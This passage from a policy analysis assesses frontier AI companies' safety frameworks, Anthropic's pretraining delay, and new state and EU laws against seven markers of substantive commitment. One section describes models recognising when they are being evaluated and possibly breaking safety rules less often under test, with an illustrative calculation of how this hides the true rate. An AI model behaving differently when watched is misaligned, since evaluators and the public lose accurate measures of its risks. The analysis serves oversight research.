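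*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the company never bound itself as tightly as people thought. That describes the text fairly, but the default has changed. Anthropic once had to justify an exception to proceed without adequate safeguards, and now no rule requires it to stop in a close race.

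Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that the company's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie, but argues that Anthropic dropped its promise as soon as keeping it became a disadvantage. It also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it made the change. GovAI was concerned that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

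OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added provisions about competitors to their frameworks. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can loosen its requirements, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The second version also loosened the framework by removing persuasion from the categories that could trigger safeguards.

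Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set thresholds but mostly described how the company intended to respond if models reached them. The February 2025 revision recommended a level of security for each threshold, but the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. A third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

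OpenAI's clause applies after a competitor has released something dangerous, while Google DeepMind's makes the company's own participation uncertain from the start. Of the three, only Anthropic's policy specifies when good conduct by competitors would oblige the company to slow down. All three policies leave the company to judge what its competitors are doing, usually without access to their unpublished tests.

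### When safety cost something

The clearest case of a framework leading to earlier protection is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but applied them because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, which existed before the model did.

The largest visible sacrifices came in late 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic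 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the delay.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

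As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how much these measures would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives its median estimates:

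| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later, respectively |

A six-week delay to a training run slows AI progress by only an estimated two or three days, because researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them when the run begins. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model because it applies again to each new generation. Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low and describes the forecasts for the longer wait as highly uncertain. The estimate for the 14-day wait also assumes that Anthropic will continue it, although the company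 has only called it an experiment.

The delay may still have been useful despite this estimate. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training a more capable model, and six weeks of work by 100 more people might do that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But he also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and it seems very small as a way of slowing AI down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

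Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. They may have risen for other reasons, or because investors thought better security would protect the company's value.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both are guesses, and settling the matter would require seeing the schedule from before the decision and how the company used its computers during the delay.

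The announcement also came at a politically useful time. Johnson notes that it followed midterm elections in which voters turned against AI companies, and that the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority for the new majority. One LessWrong commenter was suspicious because the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress met. But in the essay, Amodei called for a law that would require testing and let the government block dangerous models, and he opposed broad limits on state AI laws. Asking for a law seems unlikely to prevent regulation, though it could help Anthropic shape it.

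In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The November delay is some evidence against that conclusion. But Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and he presented the delay as a choice the company had made before any problem arose. He did not say that the policy required it. The episode therefore shows that Anthropic's managers will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the company's framework could make them do so.

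### Learning or retreat

Anthropic has always called its safety policy a living document, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless. When Anthropic wrote the first version, it had to guess which AI abilities would matter and how to test for them. But a company can also revise its promises because of commercial pressure, and give the same reasons as a company that has learned something.

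Anthropic says it will try to avoid making its public safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Readers can apply the same standard to the whole policy by asking whether a rule changed because it had proved mistaken or because the company was about to break it. The unmeasurable safety margin looks like a mistake that Anthropic corrected. The insider exclusion, at least judging by its timing, looks more like a change made because the company was about to break the rule.

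The end of the unconditional pause doesn't fit either one neatly. Anthropic argued that a promise to pause unilaterally might backfire, not that pausing had turned out to be unnecessary for safety. That argument was already available in 2023. The difference by February 2026 was that Anthropic's models were closer to the thresholds, and that month the company wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that they had crossed one. The new policy may be wiser than the old one, but it weakens the commitment to pause.

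The new reporting duties, however, are evidence of substance. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic's August risk report because Anthropic had written one and shared a fuller version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of such reviews. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. The reviewers expected different terms in future. Johnson reports that METR and other evaluators now work within the company with access like an employee's.

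Anthropic has also met some of its public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a promise to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as hundreds of outside participants in its reward programme. The company declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing the system with the participants. The goal was specific and had a deadline the company could have publicly missed, but the company chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

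Mowshowitz doubts that such progress answers the main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's practices push competitors to match them. Mowshowitz thinks the industry's best practices are still badly inadequate, and that Anthropic speeds up the race to build more powerful AI in order to spread them. On that view, a company could learn from every revision and still not be safe enough.

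Outsiders could test the competitor argument. If Anthropic dropped its promise only because others would not match it, it should accept a binding legal duty to stop that applies to every company. Amodei's proposals are consistent with that, but Congress has not passed such a law, so Anthropic has not had to give anything up. The same applies to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which could restore stricter promises if their competitors adopted comparable safeguards.

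Some evidence should arrive sooner. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the training delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January. If the company publishes what it wanted to improve and an outside evaluator confirms the improvement before training starts, the delay will have made training conditional on that progress. If training starts on the new date without those steps, the delay will only have changed the schedule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI research in January. Anthropic's next risk report, due by February, will be the first since it declared that it had met its research threshold.

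## Frontier AI commitments judged by the markers

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. New York and Illinois will enforce similar laws from January 1, 2027, and the EU has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. No government had these powers when the companies made their promises in Washington and Seoul, so some of those promises now have more of the seven markers than they did in 2024.

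### What now stands behind the promises

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover but sets no required level of safety for any of them.

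| Promise | What California can enforce | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Describing its security and following the description | How strong the security is |
| Testing before release | Publishing a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release | Which tests to run and which results are acceptable |
| Published reports | Publishing on time, without materially false or misleading statements | What to redact, within limits |
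| Stopping rules | Following any rule in its current framework | Whether to have a rule, and when to change it |

SB 53's reporting duty is stricter than the Seoul promise, which set no deadline. The law requires the report by the time a company makes a model available for others to use. It exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but a free public release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to fit into that exemption. A dispute like the one over Deep Think could still recur, because each company defines in its framework how much an updated model must change to need a new report.

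The law is weaker on stolen model weights. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. State officials might therefore not learn of a theft until it was too late to prevent the harm.

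Stopping rules get the least support. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause. SB 53 was already in force, but it required only that the company publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The three state laws overlap heavily. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents and who checks their work.

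| Law | In force | Reports of serious incidents | Outside audit | Whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | None | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | Yes |

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of California's bill required an annual audit from 2030, but lawmakers removed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an audit requirement in New York's law, but the amended version has none. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that Illinois bars the auditor and the company from having a financial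 interest in each other and requires the company to publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit.

These audits may achieve as little as certification did in the chemical industry. In Illinois, each company will also hire its own auditor, which can make the auditor more lenient.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to co-regulation. Independent experts wrote it, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, which found no Chinese company on the list. Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul promises, nine have signed at least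 the safety chapter. One of them is Mistral, which by June 2026 had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

Meta refused to sign any of the EU code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. As in the EPA's 33/50 programme, less scrutiny could weaken the pressure on companies to keep their promises.

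With these laws in place, the seven markers give different verdicts on the four kinds of promise.

| Marker | Model weights | Testing before release | Published reports | Stopping rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders can test the result | No | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| 2. Outsiders can impose a penalty | Small fines | Small fines | Small fines | Only while the rule exists |
| 3. Pressure continues | Weakly | Partly | Yes | Weakly |
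| 4. Few firms or a single gate | Few firms, no gate | Few firms, no gate | Few firms, no gate | Few firms, no gate |
| 5. Low cost for the business at stake | Probably not | Partly | Yes | No |
| 6. Wording that a firm can break | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| 7. Kept once enforceable | Unknown | Unknown | So far | Weakened |

### Whether outsiders can test the results

The FTC's teenage shoppers could test a shop without its permission. Outsiders can also test an AI model without permission once it is on sale, but they usually need the company's consent to test it before release or to examine the company's security.

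The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary agreements to evaluate models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such reviews in May. An executive order in June set up a process for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a company had followed the framework, or whether following it would achieve much.

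Private evaluators sometimes see data that companies don't publish. METR was able to disagree with Anthropic about the company's research threshold because it had access to unpublished figures, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

SB 53 does little to fill these gaps. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The group lobbies for AI safety laws, but the text of SB 53 supports its point.

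Whistleblowers are therefore important, but California's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a broken rule must rely on the state's older whistleblower law. California and Illinois both require companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

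Some employees have instead resigned and criticised their companies in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The warnings are more credible because both men gave up their jobs, and Robinson knew the reports that outsiders depend on. But each resignation reflects one person's judgement and doesn't show how often a company breaks its rules, and satisfied employees rarely make news.

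The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, and it confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, as it did when a game publisher misled buyers about a rating. That power could make false safety claims expensive, but an investigation of past conduct isn't a regular test and can't show whether a company's next model is safe.

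The model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem that the shoppers did not have and that full access does not solve. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's tasks, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 1.4% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%), roughly a seventh of the rate in ordinary tasks. The 10% and 1% are invented, but the 96% comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reported how often an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

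A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, and its result would still be accurate if it were equally suspicious in ordinary use. But the evaluator can't easily tell whether either is the case. Extra tests, which companies were less likely to expect, exposed a similar problem with online platforms, but a surprise test is harder to arrange when the model can recognise it from the task itself.

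### Penalties and gates

The fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the California law's main duties, takes in more than $1 million a day. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). These amounts can't by themselves deter a company that gains weeks on its competitors by skipping a test. A company found to have lied about safety might lose more from lawsuits and departing customers, just as Take-Two lost far more from returned games than the rating board could have fined it.

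A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a much stronger penalty. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and fine companies that disobeyed up to $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation lasting six weeks could cost a company $420 million. The order would also act as an emergency gate.

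A few companies build the best models, but any of them can release one on its own website, and nobody has a permanent power to refuse it, as console makers do with games. The executive order that President Trump signed in June requires no licence or clearance for new models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

### Lobbying and the future of the state laws

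Continued pressure depends partly on whether the state laws survive, and companies have taken different sides on them. New York lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. After the technology industry lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a weaker version, then signed the original in December once lawmakers had agreed to amend it (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law gives a state regulator broad power to write rules, so it could later become more specific than California's.

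OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability and harm to open-source developers, Particle News reports. One group, CCIA, argued that no credible independent audit industry existed yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The Illinois House passed the bill 110–0. The two companies' support is some evidence that they accept outside checks. But they already publish frameworks, so the law adds less work for them than for competitors that don't.

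Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have so far failed. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Republicans later dropped a similar measure from the annual defence bill.

That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed statement that federal rules override some of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado weakened its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it from xAI and the Justice Department, so a legal challenge may affect a law even if it doesn't succeed.

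A bipartisan draft in June proposed suspending some of the states' power to regulate AI developers for three years in exchange for federal duties on the companies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's framework and reporting duties closely followed the state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, with narrower limits on the states and mandatory independent audits of the largest developers, according to its sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

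It is hard to predict what Congress will do about AI. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, while McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, described lawmakers as more willing to regulate. Democrats take control of the House in January, which Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, says could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Companies now face a stronger threat of regulation than at any time since they made their first commitments, although a weak federal law that overrode state laws would reduce the pressure on them.

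### Whether the promises prevented laws

California's lawmakers used the promises as an argument for legislation. They wrote in SB 53 that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that reporting had to become compulsory because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The German government had similarly cited uneven results under a voluntary promise when it proposed its hate speech law.

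Opponents mostly gave other reasons. An earlier California State Assembly analysis reports the argument that there was too little evidence of danger to justify regulation, which might stifle innovation. Hochul objected that the duties were vague, and CCIA objected that there were too few auditors.

But a preemptive commitment can also succeed by weakening a law. Companies invented the self-written frameworks that California, New York and Illinois made compulsory. Without an existing practice to copy, a legislature might have set minimum standards for security or testing. It might also have passed no law at all, since a familiar practice is easier to require than an untried one. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, said that it "does a little, not enough".

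The federal government has relied more on voluntary arrangements. Trump postponed a broader version of the June order after reported calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. In October the White House and some leading companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. The commitment appeared while the FRONTIER Act was before Congress, and Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a modest programme can reduce support for a law if most of the industry joins. The timing doesn't show that the companies intended to weaken support for the bill. Its sponsors were still revising it in November.

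### Cost, wording and what happens under enforcement

The promises clearly differ in how much they burden companies. Companies that already write model cards can publish reports cheaply, and a report may help sell the model. Protecting weights from a foreign government is likely to be expensive and to slow down a company's own researchers. Stopping could make a company fall behind its competitors. If companies keep the promises that burden them least, reports should last longest and stopping rules should weaken first, which is what has happened so far.

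The wording of a company's framework matters more now that California can punish the company for breaking it. If a company broke a numerical limit, the attorney general would only have to compare two numbers. The company could still argue that the limit didn't cover that model, as xAI did in 2025 when it appeared to break its limit on lying. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards gives the attorney general no number to check. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises unless regulators set minimum standards, as New York's could.

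Evidence on the seventh marker is still thin. Online platforms shortened their lists of promises under the EU's disinformation code just before audits began. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause at a similar point, the month after SB 53 made its framework enforceable. But the company gave a reason other than the law, and a $1 million fine seems too small to have decided the matter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also added conditions about competitors months before SB 53 passed, so competition better explains all three companies' changes.

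### The case for substance and the case against

Defenders of the commitments can point to costly steps that no law required, such as Anthropic's early use of stronger safeguards and its delayed training run. The Seoul promise probably prompted several companies to write their first frameworks, and three states have since made such frameworks compulsory. Even if some companies signed only to look responsible, they helped create a legal duty that they can't escape by leaving a voluntary scheme. Two leading companies also supported compulsory audits, which companies with purely cosmetic commitments would have good reason to oppose.

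The opposing case starts with the timing of rule changes. Anthropic relaxed its security standard just before it had to meet it, and four leading companies, including Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to stop. On this view, companies improved their documents because doing so required little of them, but weakened the rules that might have kept a dangerous model from being built as soon as those rules began to matter. Anthropic's delays were voluntary decisions by its managers, so they don't show that a framework can bind a company whose managers want to continue.

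Both cases are largely right because they concern different promises. Published reports are substantive and are now backed by law. Testing before release is substantive at the companies that let outsiders take part, but nobody has shown that it would stop a profitable model from being released. Outsiders know too little about the security of model weights to judge it. The stopping rules now look mostly cosmetic as promises, although a company may still choose to stop.

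### Where the comparison with other industries fails

The markers come from harms that people could count. Researchers had 304 serious chemical accidents to study, and reactors shut down often enough to show a trend. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen only once. If the chance of one were 2% a year, five years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time. If safety measures halved the risk, that would rise to about 95%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the measures worked.

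That weakens the requirement that outsiders can test the result, because for the worst risks they can test only substitutes, such as a model's behavior in an experiment. It also makes waiting for evidence dangerous. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the California Assembly's earlier analysis, warns that early measures may prove unnecessary but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

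AI also changes faster than the checks on it. The FTC tested the same kind of sale for 12 years, but an AI evaluator may have to replace a test within months because every new model passes it. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. California will review its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year from 2027, but any change will need a new law. A marker such as precise wording is therefore less reliable for AI, because a precise limit can become irrelevant before anyone breaks it.

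Rivalry may be the most important difference. Nuclear utilities could lend each other inspectors without losing many customers, but AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn how to build a better model. An AI company that delays a model may also lose customers to a competitor within weeks, even though AI companies share the utilities' fear that one company's disaster could bring strict rules on all of them. Peer pressure like INPO's would therefore probably be weaker among AI companies, making them more dependent on regulators that can inspect every competitor and hold them all to the same rule.
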